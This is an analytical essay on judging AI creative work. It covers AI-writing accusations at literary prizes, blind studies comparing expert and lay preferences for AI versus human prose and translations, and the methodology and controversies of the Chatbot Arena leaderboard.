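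The Foundation had evidence unavailable to any detector, because it could question the writers and follow each story through its drafts. Its statement describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't check how strong it was. Pangram's figures conflict with the Foundation's review, and no public evidence shows which is right.

The Caine Prize for African Writing faced the same conflict in October. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of *The Blue Fighter*, the winning story by Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, and had classed the stories of all 25 previous winners as human-written. Kundizeza denied using AI. The organisers hired a digital forensics investigator, who examined the metadata of four drafts, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. They found no evidence of AI use and upheld the award on 11 November, according to the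 Caine Prize's *Press* page. From 2027 the prize will require AI declarations and give its judges guidance on raising concerns. Kundizeza told the Associated Press that he was relieved (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

Working files can also be used as evidence against a writer. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, removed the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien's novel from their longlist in September after an investigation. His publisher dropped him the following month, when an outside review reportedly found signs of AI use in the metadata of his working documents. The publisher said it still didn't know how much AI he had used, and Orélien had denied that a machine wrote any of his sentences.

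NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the authors accused in these scandals were nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the accusations racist. A 2023 study found that many detectors misclassified non-native English speakers' writing as AI-generated, but it predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. Even a fair detector would not entirely remove the concern, because people still decide which prizes and authors to check.

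### A prize that counted its AI entries

For most competitions, nobody knows how many entrants used AI and lost. The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a Japanese prize for very short fiction, is an exception because it allows AI and counts the entries that used it. In 2026 the organisers classed 491 of the 2,107 entries (23.3%) as partly AI-made. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu's list of such prizes, gives these figures.

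Three winners out of four looks far better than 23.3% of entries. But the 491 are spread over the whole competition, and Yu gives no figure for the general division alone. That missing figure matters a great deal. If AI made no difference to an entry's chances, the probability that at least three of four winners had used it would depend on how common it was in their division:

| Share of general-division entries that used AI | Chance that at least 3 of 4 winners used it |
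|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2% |
| 23.3% | 4.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 31.3% |

If adults used AI much more than younger entrants did, the result would not be very surprising. And with only four winners, one different decision by the jury would change the result.

"Used AI" also covers very different amounts of help. *Genome Tower*, the grand prize winner, apparently used it only for the name of a fictional disease. Another winner, En Shijima, said working with AI felt more like choosing than writing. The third, Rino Takinouchi, had ChatGPT produce initial material, then corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, wrote a new ending and added a scientific element. Counting all three as AI successes is therefore a poor way to judge how much the jury liked machine-written prose.

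In 2022, an AI-assisted story won a Hoshi prize for the first time. Its author, writing as Kamome Ashizawa, had made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. Ashizawa personally wrote most of the winning story, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated, which suggests that the amount of human writing still mattered then.

A 2023 contest in the Chinese province of Jiangsu came closer to an experiment. The organiser invited Shen Yang, a Tsinghua University professor, to enter a science fiction story whose text and title came from an AI system after 66 rounds of prompting. The judges were not told, and the story won a second prize. The award was not very selective, since 18 stories shared second prize and about 90 of some 200 entries won something.

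### Only exposed entries are known

Outside the Hoshi award, the known cases have been selected in two ways. Contests rarely publish losing entries, so the public hardly ever sees an AI entry that a jury rejected. Winning AI entries then come to light when viewers notice visible flaws or the entrant confesses.

Suppose entrants submit 1,000 AI-made pictures to competitions, 50 win, and viewers identify ten of the winners as AI-made. The public sees ten successes and none of the 950 losses, which makes AI work look better than it is. Those ten are also the clumsiest winners, so people may conclude that AI pictures always have garbled lettering, although 40 other winners went unnoticed. This makes AI work look easier to spot than it is, and juries look more careless than they may be.

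The success of online viewers needs the same caution, because a crowd can catch what a jury missed even if the typical viewer is no sharper than the typical juror. A jury has perhaps five members, while a notorious picture may have thousands of viewers. If each person independently has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of five jurors notices it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Among 1,000 viewers, it is more than 99.9%. Viewers can also take their time over a single picture, and they know what to look for once somebody has voiced a suspicion.

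A crowd that large will also raise false alarms, and a false accusation can damage a writer's career. The Hohhot photograph still reflects badly on its jury, because nonsense lettering on a worker's vest is a defect in a documentary photograph even if no juror has ever thought about AI.

But most juries judged merit and left eligibility to the organisers. The Colorado judges didn't change their assessment when they learned about Midjourney. These cases show that AI-assisted work can satisfy a jury that isn't checking for it, but not how often a jury that was checking would be wrong.

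### Can judges tell who made it?

Experiments can measure how often people misidentify the source of a work, because the researchers know who or what made it. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024), 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five written by ChatGPT in that poet's style. They identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

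A shortfall of 3.4 points across more than 16,000 answers is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers noticed differences between the two sets of poems but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Porter and Machery suggest that people mistook the difficulty of real poems for machine incoherence and saw the plainness of ChatGPT's verse as a sign of human writing. Most participants rarely read poetry. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, which is far behind the systems of 2026.

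People who often use AI writing tools can identify AI prose much more accurately than people who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked annotators to classify 300 nonfiction articles as human-written or AI-generated and explain their decisions. Annotators with little experience of these tools did about as well as guessing. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI articles to disguise them. The frequent users recognised words and sentence patterns that AI overuses, and subtler signs such as an even, formal tone.

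The majority vote accounts for part of this accuracy. If each of five judges is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 99.1% of the time. But adding inexperienced judges would not help, because they would be guessing, and their majority vote would be no more accurate than chance.

These results help explain how experienced literary judges could miss what an AI specialist thought he saw at once. People who are skilled at judging fiction may not know how chatbots tend to write. The results don't show that Mollick was right about Nazir's story, though. Russell and colleagues used nonfiction written entirely by humans or entirely by machines, whereas many competition entries are fiction and some mix human and AI work, as *Genome Tower* did with one invented disease that no reader could have identified as AI's.

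Screening every entry would also produce many false accusations, even with good readers. If 5% of the Commonwealth Prize's 7,806 entries were AI-written, and a screening panel caught 95% of those while wrongly accusing 2% of the human authors, it would catch about 371 AI stories and accuse about 148 innocent writers. More than a quarter of its accusations would be false, and that fraction would rise if fewer entrants used AI.

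Competitions can get better evidence by asking for more than the finished work. One Chinese photography contest requires the camera's original file before a picture can enter the final round, according to Beijing News. Writers can supply drafts, as Nazir and Kundizeza did, although drafts are easier to fabricate now that AI can write them too.

### What an AI label does to the score

If the organisers know that AI made an entry, telling the jury may lower the entry's marks even if no rule forbids AI, as Haverals's test with Queneau's passages suggested.

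Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, used only AI-generated paintings and labelled each one at random as human-made or AI-made. Because the labels were random, any consistent difference in ratings had to come from the labels. People liked the paintings labelled human-made more and rated them higher for beauty, profundity and worth.

Porter and Machery found a similar result for poetry in a second experiment, in which 696 people rated poems. They told some participants that a human had written the poems, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants who believed the poems were by AI rated them lower than those who believed a human had written them, whether the real author was a human or AI.

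Raj, Berg and Seamans also found the penalty in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which covers 16 experiments on creative writing with about 27,000 participants in all. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by about 6% on average, and the researchers found no reliable way to remove the effect. On a ten-point scale, that would turn a 7.0 into roughly a 6.6. A drop of that size would not let a weak rival win, but it could easily change the order of the finalists, whom earlier juries already struggled to separate.

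Astray's flamingo avoided this problem because every entry in his category carried the same AI label, so any penalty applied equally and could not affect the ranking. In an ordinary contest, the penalty falls only on entrants who admit to using AI, which gives entrants who use it a reason to hide it. The declarations that the Caine Prize will require from 2027 will create this incentive if the judges see them. Organisers could instead withhold the declarations until the jurors have submitted their marks, then decide whether each winner is eligible.

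## Do experts and ordinary readers prefer the same outputs?

Experts and lay readers often disagree about the quality of creative writing, even in blind tests, where an AI label can't lower a work's marks. In one blind experiment with 2024 models, expert judges preferred the human text in more than four out of five pairs, while lay judges were close to evenly split. When the researchers trained one of the models on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI text in most comparisons.

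### Trained writers against three models

For the experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, to imitate 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three writers imitated each author, for $75 an excerpt. Their instructions contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a content summary for the new excerpt, which was to be 200 to 450 words long. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The result was 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI text.

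The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate copy of the model further on the work of each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They trained the copy to turn each description back into the author's own words, leaving out the passage that the competitors had to recreate. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, making 90 pairs in total.

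The 28 writers also served as the expert judges, though never on their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from Britain and the United States. A panel of three experts and a panel of five lay judges compared each pair, and each panel decided by majority. The judges chose the better-written text. In a separate task, they saw the author's original passage and chose the text closer to the author's style. The table shows how often each panel preferred the human text.

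| Question | AI text from | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Prompted models | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Better written | Fine-tuned model | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closer to the author | Prompted models | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closer to the author | Fine-tuned model | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs in the first comparison, but preferred the AI text in 62.2% in the second. Lay judges leaned towards the AI text on quality both times, though their first result could be due to chance, since they preferred the human text in 66 of 150 pairs (44.0%).

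A companion study with a much larger lay panel makes chance an unlikely explanation. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used the same experts but 516 lay readers, who clearly preferred the prompted models' prose. The reported odds ratio of 1.82 makes that preference look larger than it was. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text, and because judges had to choose one or the other, it equals the square of the odds of choosing the AI text. Those odds were therefore about 1.35, which means lay readers chose the AI text about 57% of the time. The same conversion shows that individual experts chose the human text about 73% of the time. When the experts' votes were combined by majority, the human text won in 82.7% of pairs.

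Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts' and lay readers' verdicts on the fine-tuned model, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did find one with a larger panel. Experts chose the AI text as better written 58% of the time and lay readers 70%, a smaller gap than before fine-tuning.

Experts also agreed with each other far more than lay judges did. The experts' kappa for writing quality was 0.41 with the prompted models and 0.67 with the fine-tuned one, while lay kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.22 across both questions. If kappa is used as r in the Spearman–Brown formula, three experts at 0.41 have a panel reliability of 0.68. Five lay judges at 0.08, the larger study's figure for the prompted models, have a panel reliability of only 0.30. Matching the three experts would take about 24 lay judges, and the larger panel would make the lay verdict more reliable without bringing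 it closer to the experts' verdict.

Several features of the study limit what the reversal shows. A page of prose reveals little about plot or structure, and the models are now far out of date. The expert judges had been doing the same exercise as the people they judged, so they may have favoured solutions like their own. The writers were paid to imitate other authors, which may not have brought out their best work. The fine-tuned model also had far more of each author's writing to draw on, since its training text was on average 583 times as long as the prompt.

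The 90 fine-tuned pairs contain only 30 AI texts, so one excerpt that happened to be good could win three times. But when Chakrabarty and colleagues pooled all their readers' judgments, the AI text won more than half the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so the result doesn't come from just a few authors.

### Did fine-tuning only remove the experts' cues?

Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning may have removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornate language that experts had used to tell AI prose from human prose. If that is all it did, experts had mostly been penalizing flaws in style that developers can remove through training.

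The size of the change is easier to see with GPT-4o alone, because it was the only model that was fine-tuned. Experts preferred its output in 12% of pairs when it was only prompted and in 62.2% after fine-tuning, although the second figure covers 30 authors instead of 50. Lay judges preferred its output about as often before fine-tuning as after, and the difference was not significant.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the explanation with Pangram, an AI detector. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted texts, those with higher Pangram scores did worse with the experts. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this link, and three measured habits of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

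Clichés therefore explain about a quarter of the link, and the rest remains unexplained. The calculation also can't show why experts mark clichés down. They might do so because a cliché suggests a machine wrote the text, or because it is bad writing. If it is bad writing, fine-tuning improved the text and the experts were right to change their verdicts.

The rise in experts' agreement, from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67, is harder to explain by the loss of cues. If experts had depended on a few telltale habits, they should have agreed less once those habits were gone. Their agreement rose, so they still saw differences between the texts and usually saw the same ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that fine-tuned prose is "indistinguishable even to trained writers". That may be true of authorship, but the experts could still tell the texts apart by quality.

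In 81.1% of their verdicts, experts found that the fine-tuned text sounded more like the author than the human imitation did. Removing clichés and other bad habits wouldn't be enough to make prose sound like Junot Díaz, so the model must have learned something from his books.

Neither study tested whether experts would prefer the prompted texts if an editor cut the clichés and changed nothing else. If they did, that would mean the clichés were the main problem. The reversal also shows that expert verdicts on AI prose may not last. A panel that read only the prompted models' output would have judged it far worse than trained writers' work, but spending a median of $81 per author, mostly on fine-tuning, reversed that judgment.

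### What the writers said when they found out

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers gave hour-long interviews. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had sent each of them 15 pairs in advance. In ten, a judge had preferred AI prose to the writer's own work, and in the other five, the writer had preferred AI prose to a colleague's.

One writer was "pretty horrified". Another, who often edits school essays and had felt good at spotting AI, found the excerpts "surprising and frightening". A third went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" The choice of examples probably strengthened these reactions, since the AI text had won all 15 pairs.

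Some writers questioned the standards they had used. One suspected they had looked mainly for readability and passed over something more unusual. Others placed the value of writing in the act rather than the finished text. One called writing "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which people lose when they let a machine write for them. That may be a good reason to write, but it doesn't show which excerpt was better. A standard that a judge adopts after an unwelcome result is also weaker evidence than the reasons that judge wrote down while still blind.

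The writers mostly lost confidence in their ability to recognise AI. Their blind judgments of quality had become more consistent with each other, even if the writers disliked the results.

### Better perception or different taste?

Experts may have disagreed with lay judges about the prompted models because they notice merits and faults that other readers miss, or because they have learned to like different things.

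The reasons judges gave fit both explanations. Lay judges praised texts that flowed well or were easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay judges, and more often quoted particular lines. Two experts who compared imitations of Annie Ernaux independently objected to the same fault, a narrator who explained too much. This suggests a difference in perception. But one lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. That complaint is a mistake when judging which text sounds like Wallace, but a reasonable matter of taste when judging which is better written.

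Experts and lay judges disagreed less when they were given a criterion. On the prompted models, the gap between them was 19.3 percentage points when they judged which text was closer to the author and had the original to check against. It was 38.7 points when they judged writing quality and had to rely on their own idea of good prose. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that much of the disagreement was about what makes writing good.

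Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue more broadly in *The Reader is the Metric* that experts and ordinary readers differ in taste. They combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and swings in mood. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, then recorded which features the prediction relied on most. Sorting the readers by these features alone produced a group of mainly lay readers, whose choices depended more on readability and sentence structure, and a group of mainly experts, whose choices depended more on themes, rhythm and changes of feeling. Literature students fell into both groups.

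Readers' preference for AI stories varied widely between datasets. Business students preferred the AI story in 57.6% of comparisons, literature students in 23.0%, and two panels of critics and other literary professionals in 13.1% and 2.2%. But the human stories differed too. The business students compared stories by a small language model with stories by average writers, while the panel at 2.2% compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. No reader appears in more than one dataset, so we can't tell how much of the variation is due to the readers' expertise and how much to the quality of the human writing.

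Marco and colleagues' division of readers into two groups may have the same problem. A feature can help predict a reader's choices only if the stories that reader judged differ in it, so the groups may partly reflect differences between the datasets rather than between the readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's comparison is stronger here because both panels judged the same pairs.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) devised 15 questions, modelled on how publishers choose manuscripts, for judging Spanish microfiction of no more than 300 words. In the first round, which contained only human stories, scholars with doctorates tended to give higher marks to stories by more experienced authors, a small sign that they could detect skill. In the second, enthusiastic readers slightly preferred stories from ChatGPT-3.5 to those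 from a fine-tuned GPT-2, a much older model. Because the scholars' round included no AI stories, the study doesn't show how the two groups would differ on the same AI text.

Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues also object to Porter and Machery's finding that people rated ChatGPT's poems above famous ones. They argue that ratings from people who seldom read poetry measure immediate appeal and miss the depth that makes a poem last. This objection is fair if the question is literary merit, but those ratings are useful to a publisher who wants to know what occasional readers enjoy.

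### What translators can see

Judgments of a translation can be right or wrong, because the original text limits what a good version can say. The evidence that experts notice more than ordinary readers is therefore better for translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) summarises a comparison in which crowd workers in 11 languages rated machine translations higher than professional translators did, perhaps because they missed subtle differences. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators marked errors in news translations by type, and their marks clearly separated human from machine work at a time when some researchers were claiming that the two were equal.

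Untrained judges can sometimes see a difference in quality that the scoring method hides. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) had four language students and four professional translators judge translations of literary passages. When judges scored every version from 0 to 6, the professionals placed the published human translation above the leading machine versions in 94.4% of cases, and the students in about 42%. When the same students had to pick the best and worst of four or five versions, they put the human translation first about 80% of the time.

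Asking the students to choose the better translation, instead of scoring each one, closed most of the gap. Part of the improvement comes from ruling out ties, which are possible on a seven-point scale and which Zhang and colleagues counted as failures. Their test also depends on the human translation being better. With only one or two professionals for each pair of languages, a single unusual judge could change the result.

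### What agreement can and can't show

High agreement among experts supports the idea that they perceive something real, but it could also come from a shared education. Several writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study said so. One said that MFA students arrive having read the same books, and another compared the sameness of AI prose with the sameness that MFA programmes encourage.

Experts without common training may hardly agree. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), technical and business specialists with at least five years' experience scored about 300 AI-written product ideas on the same written scale. For ideas in language technology, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa), was 0.48 on market size and 0.33 on innovativeness. It was only 0.06 on how specific the idea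 was, and −0.23 on whether anyone needed the product, which is less agreement than chance would predict.

Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts agreed better on which ideas were strong than on exact scores. They listed the ideas that each expert had scored above his or her own median, then compared two experts' lists by dividing the number of ideas on both by the number on at least one. This overlap was 0.71 in one case but only 0.33 to 0.43 in others. If two experts each picked half the ideas at random, a quarter would be on both lists and three quarters on at least one, giving an overlap of 0.33. The weaker results are therefore poor evidence of agreement, even though ties at the median would shorten the lists and lower that baseline.

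The experts at least had steady personal standards. An AI judge usually predicted an expert's next score better when it had seen that expert's earlier scores than when it had seen other experts' scores. But this consistency may reflect repeated errors rather than taste. For example, whether customers need a product is a question of fact, and an expert can be consistently wrong about it.

Later outcomes would therefore be the best test. A company could build some of the ideas that experts rejected and see what sells. A publisher could check which of two stories readers finish, reread or recommend, and whether experts' or ordinary readers' verdicts better predicted the result. None of these studies tracked such outcomes. Earlier evidence from peer review is discouraging, since NeurIPS reviewers' scores hardly predicted which accepted papers would be cited.

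The case that experts perceive more than ordinary readers is strongest when judges can check the output against an original, as in translation or imitation. When judges are asked only which text is better written, nobody has yet shown that experts' answers reflect more than well-developed taste.

### Do ordinary readers still prefer newer AI writing?

General readers sometimes still prefer human work to the output of newer models. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published translations of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with translations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Fifteen keen readers, who reported reading between 12 and 120 books a year, were each given two novels and read about 8,000 words of both versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons.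 After a day's break, they compared the same texts in sections of about 300 words and chose the human version in 522 of 772 cases.

These results are 63% and 68%, so closer reading changed the preference very little. The 68% result is statistically significant mainly because it rests on many more comparisons. The readers generally found the AI translations acceptable but rated the human ones smoother and more fit to publish. They identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 attempts but tended to prefer the version they believed was human, so a wrong guess could have led them to choose the AI translation.

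The lay readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study preferred the human work, unlike those in the imitation experiment. They were keener readers, and they had 30 pages to read instead of one. The human texts were also published books by professional translators, whereas Chakrabarty and Dhillon used paid exercises. Any of these differences could explain the result.

In a New York Times quiz in March 2026, by contrast, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text, Chakrabarty and colleagues report. With that many readers, the lead isn't due to chance in who took part, but the quiz had only five pairs of short passages. The human ones came from writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin, according to Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the Times had asked the AI model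 itself to choose strong pieces of writing and then write its own versions. The blogger thought that some of the chosen pieces weren't especially good.

Experts don't always prefer human work either. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five people compared scripts for short online dramas. Overall they preferred the human scripts, and some complained that the AI dialogue sounded too literary. But the professional screenwriter among them chose the AI version in 9 of 15 pairs. Someone choosing by coin toss would have a 30% chance of picking the AI version at least that often, so her choices don't show a preference for either kind of script.

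Low agreement doesn't always mean the judges lack training. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven English and psychology students compare stories by newer and older AI models. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60% to 63% of their verdicts, but their agreement (alpha) was just 0.07. An earlier panel had reached about 0.72 with the same criteria, on stories that differed much more in quality. Agreement figures from different studies don't reliably show which judges are better unless the judges saw the same texts. Of these newer studies, only the one on drama scripts gave professionals and general readers the same texts, and its two general readers also co-wrote the paper.

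## What do millions of public votes on AI answers measure?

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. Its voters need no training, and most of them judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. A model's rating therefore depends on who votes, what they ask and which models the site shows them.

### From a prompt to a rating

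On Arena, a visitor's prompt goes to two unnamed models, and the visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or rejects both. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena counts only votes cast while the names are hidden, and it draws a new pair of models after each vote.

The site chooses the pair, and some pairs come up far more often than others. In the original design, Chiang and colleagues favoured the pairs about which another vote would teach them most. If a pair already has n votes, and v is the estimated variance of its result, one more vote narrows the uncertainty by an amount proportional to

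√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

The chance of showing a pair was proportional to this number. With equal v, a pair with 100 votes was about a thousand times more likely to appear than one with 10,000. In a simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. It hardly helped with the overall scores, needing 16,400 votes instead of 17,200. The fit gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs so that frequently shown pairs don't dominate.

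The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, which determines only the differences between them, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that for years the organisers anchored the scale by setting the rating of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, at 1,114.

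### The top of the leaderboard

Chiang and colleagues reported that the text leaderboard had about 1.5 million votes in 2024. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the rating formula to the gap between each model's rating and the leader's.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Leader's expected share of votes |
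|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 52.9% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | 53.7% |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1,493 | 54.9% |

The top-rated model should thus lose about 45 of every 100 decisive votes to the fifteenth. The page gives no margins of error, so a 7-point lead may be less certain than it looks. Surprisingly, Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February, scores one point higher than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Either the newer model is no better at everyday chat, or these voters can't see the difference on the questions they ask.

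Arena also sells services to the companies it ranks. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that it launched a paid evaluation service for AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, had annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026, and raised money in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. This is a conflict of interest because Arena has a reason to please its customers. But it also has a reason to keep the ranking credible, since its evaluations would be worth little if people stopped trusting it.

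### Taking length and formatting out

People tend to vote for longer answers with more lists and bold type. Arena's remedy is style control, which adds the differences in style to the fitted model so that the software can estimate their effect and remove it from the ratings. It has been the default view since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, who used the same method for a smaller arena of their own. Up to a choice of units, their formula is

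P(A beats B) = σ(ln 10 · (R_A − R_B)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If every z is zero, this is the ordinary rating formula. The four z's describe how the two answers differ in length, headings, list items and bold passages. For length, the software starts with

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so an answer of 600 words against one of 200 gives 0.5. It then rescales these differences so that one standard deviation counts as 1. The γ's, which the software estimates together with the ratings, measure how strongly each difference sways votes.

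Arena's published coefficient for length in 2024 was 0.249, so one standard deviation of extra length multiplied an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. This is equivalent to 0.249 × 400/ln 10, or about 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place today. The other three features each accounted for only 3 to 5 points.

Style control can change which model ranks first. When the organisers introduced it in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then let the public compare the results with NVIDIA's own version. NVIDIA's version led the best of the ten by 1,182 to 1,161 without style control, but the two were level with it, at 1,094 and 1,095. Style control also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten from 365 points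 to 208.

The adjustment removes everything that goes along with length, including both padding and the completeness that a reader may rightly value. The lowest-rated assistant in *RSI Arena* had a median answer of 61 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and many people presumably marked it down because it left things out. The coefficients are also unstable. In the study's second round, two weeks later, the estimate for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39 and the estimate for bold type fell from 0.22 to about zero, although the margins of error were wide.

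Arena seems to accept that one correction doesn't suit every task. In August 2025 it found that style affected votes on search answers differently, and it went back to uncorrected ratings for search while it studied the problem, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It has also used the technique to correct for other biases. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. In these, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

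### Harder prompts, but not expert voters

Many prompts on the site are too easy to show differences between good models, and the same two models can look far apart or nearly equal depending on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues showed this by comparing GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python, a lead of nearly 590 rating points, but only 53.3% of the time on film recommendations, a lead of 23 points.

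Arena therefore publishes separate rankings for difficult prompts. "Hard" covers about a third of all prompts. "Expert", introduced in November 2025, covers the 5.5% with the deepest reasoning and most specific demands. Arena reports that the Expert ranking separates models more sharply.

The name is easy to misread because Arena selects expert-level prompts but does not check who votes on them. Someone who writes a detailed question about contract law may well be a lawyer, but could also be a tenant who copied a clause from a lease. The studies of creative writing showed that judges' training can matter a lot, and this ranking doesn't control for it.

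In rankings by occupation, the order of the models changes with the subject, and the gaps between them can be smaller than in the overall ranking. Arena's (2026) software and IT ranking, published on the same day in November, is based on 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total. The same two Gemini models lead it, but by one point instead of seven, and neither Claude Fable 5.1 nor 5.2 is in the top fifteen. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a cheap model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, trails the leader by 20 points on software prompts and by 46 overall.

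The voters probably don't represent the public. A third of the votes concern software, 77% of the early conversations were in English, and Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Having nine million votes makes the estimate of this group's preferences more precise, but not more representative of the public's.

### Private testing and Llama 4

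In the best-known criticism of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also found that the site showed closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open models combined had received 29.7%. They feared "overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics rather than general model quality" (quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026).

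Publishing only the best score exaggerates quality even if nobody tunes anything, because the winner is partly the luckiest. The size of the effect depends on the number of votes. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) shows a ranking from December 2025 in which a model with 1,111 votes had a margin of error of 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10.7. If a company tests 27 equally good variants with that many votes each, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high:

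2.0 × 10.7 ≈ 21 points

That would be enough to move from fifth place to first on today's leaderboard. Real variants differ in quality, so the top scorer also tends to be a better model, and only part of its lead is luck.

Arena defends the practice on the grounds that companies test many versions before a release anyway, and that testing them on the site gives the public a say. That is a reasonable defence of testing, but not of keeping a lucky score. Arena addressed this problem in September 2025, when it began marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. New votes are a good remedy for luck because nobody used them to choose the model.

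Some of the unequal sampling follows from the design, which sends more votes to pairs whose result is uncertain. But votes and prompts are useful training data, and Arena shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers, according to its *How It Works*. A company whose models appear more often can learn more about what these voters like, and new votes after release won't remove that advantage.

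Meta showed how large such an advantage could be. In April 2025 it announced that Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1,417, which put it in second place. Voters had judged an experimental version customised for conversation, not the version Meta released. LMArena, as the site was then called, replied that Meta should have made this clearer, and it tightened its rules. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The original rating was probably an accurate measure of how much voters liked the experimental version, but readers took it as a measure of the released one.

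### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues tested how few votes would have to be deleted to change first place. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to check. On a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two votes was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

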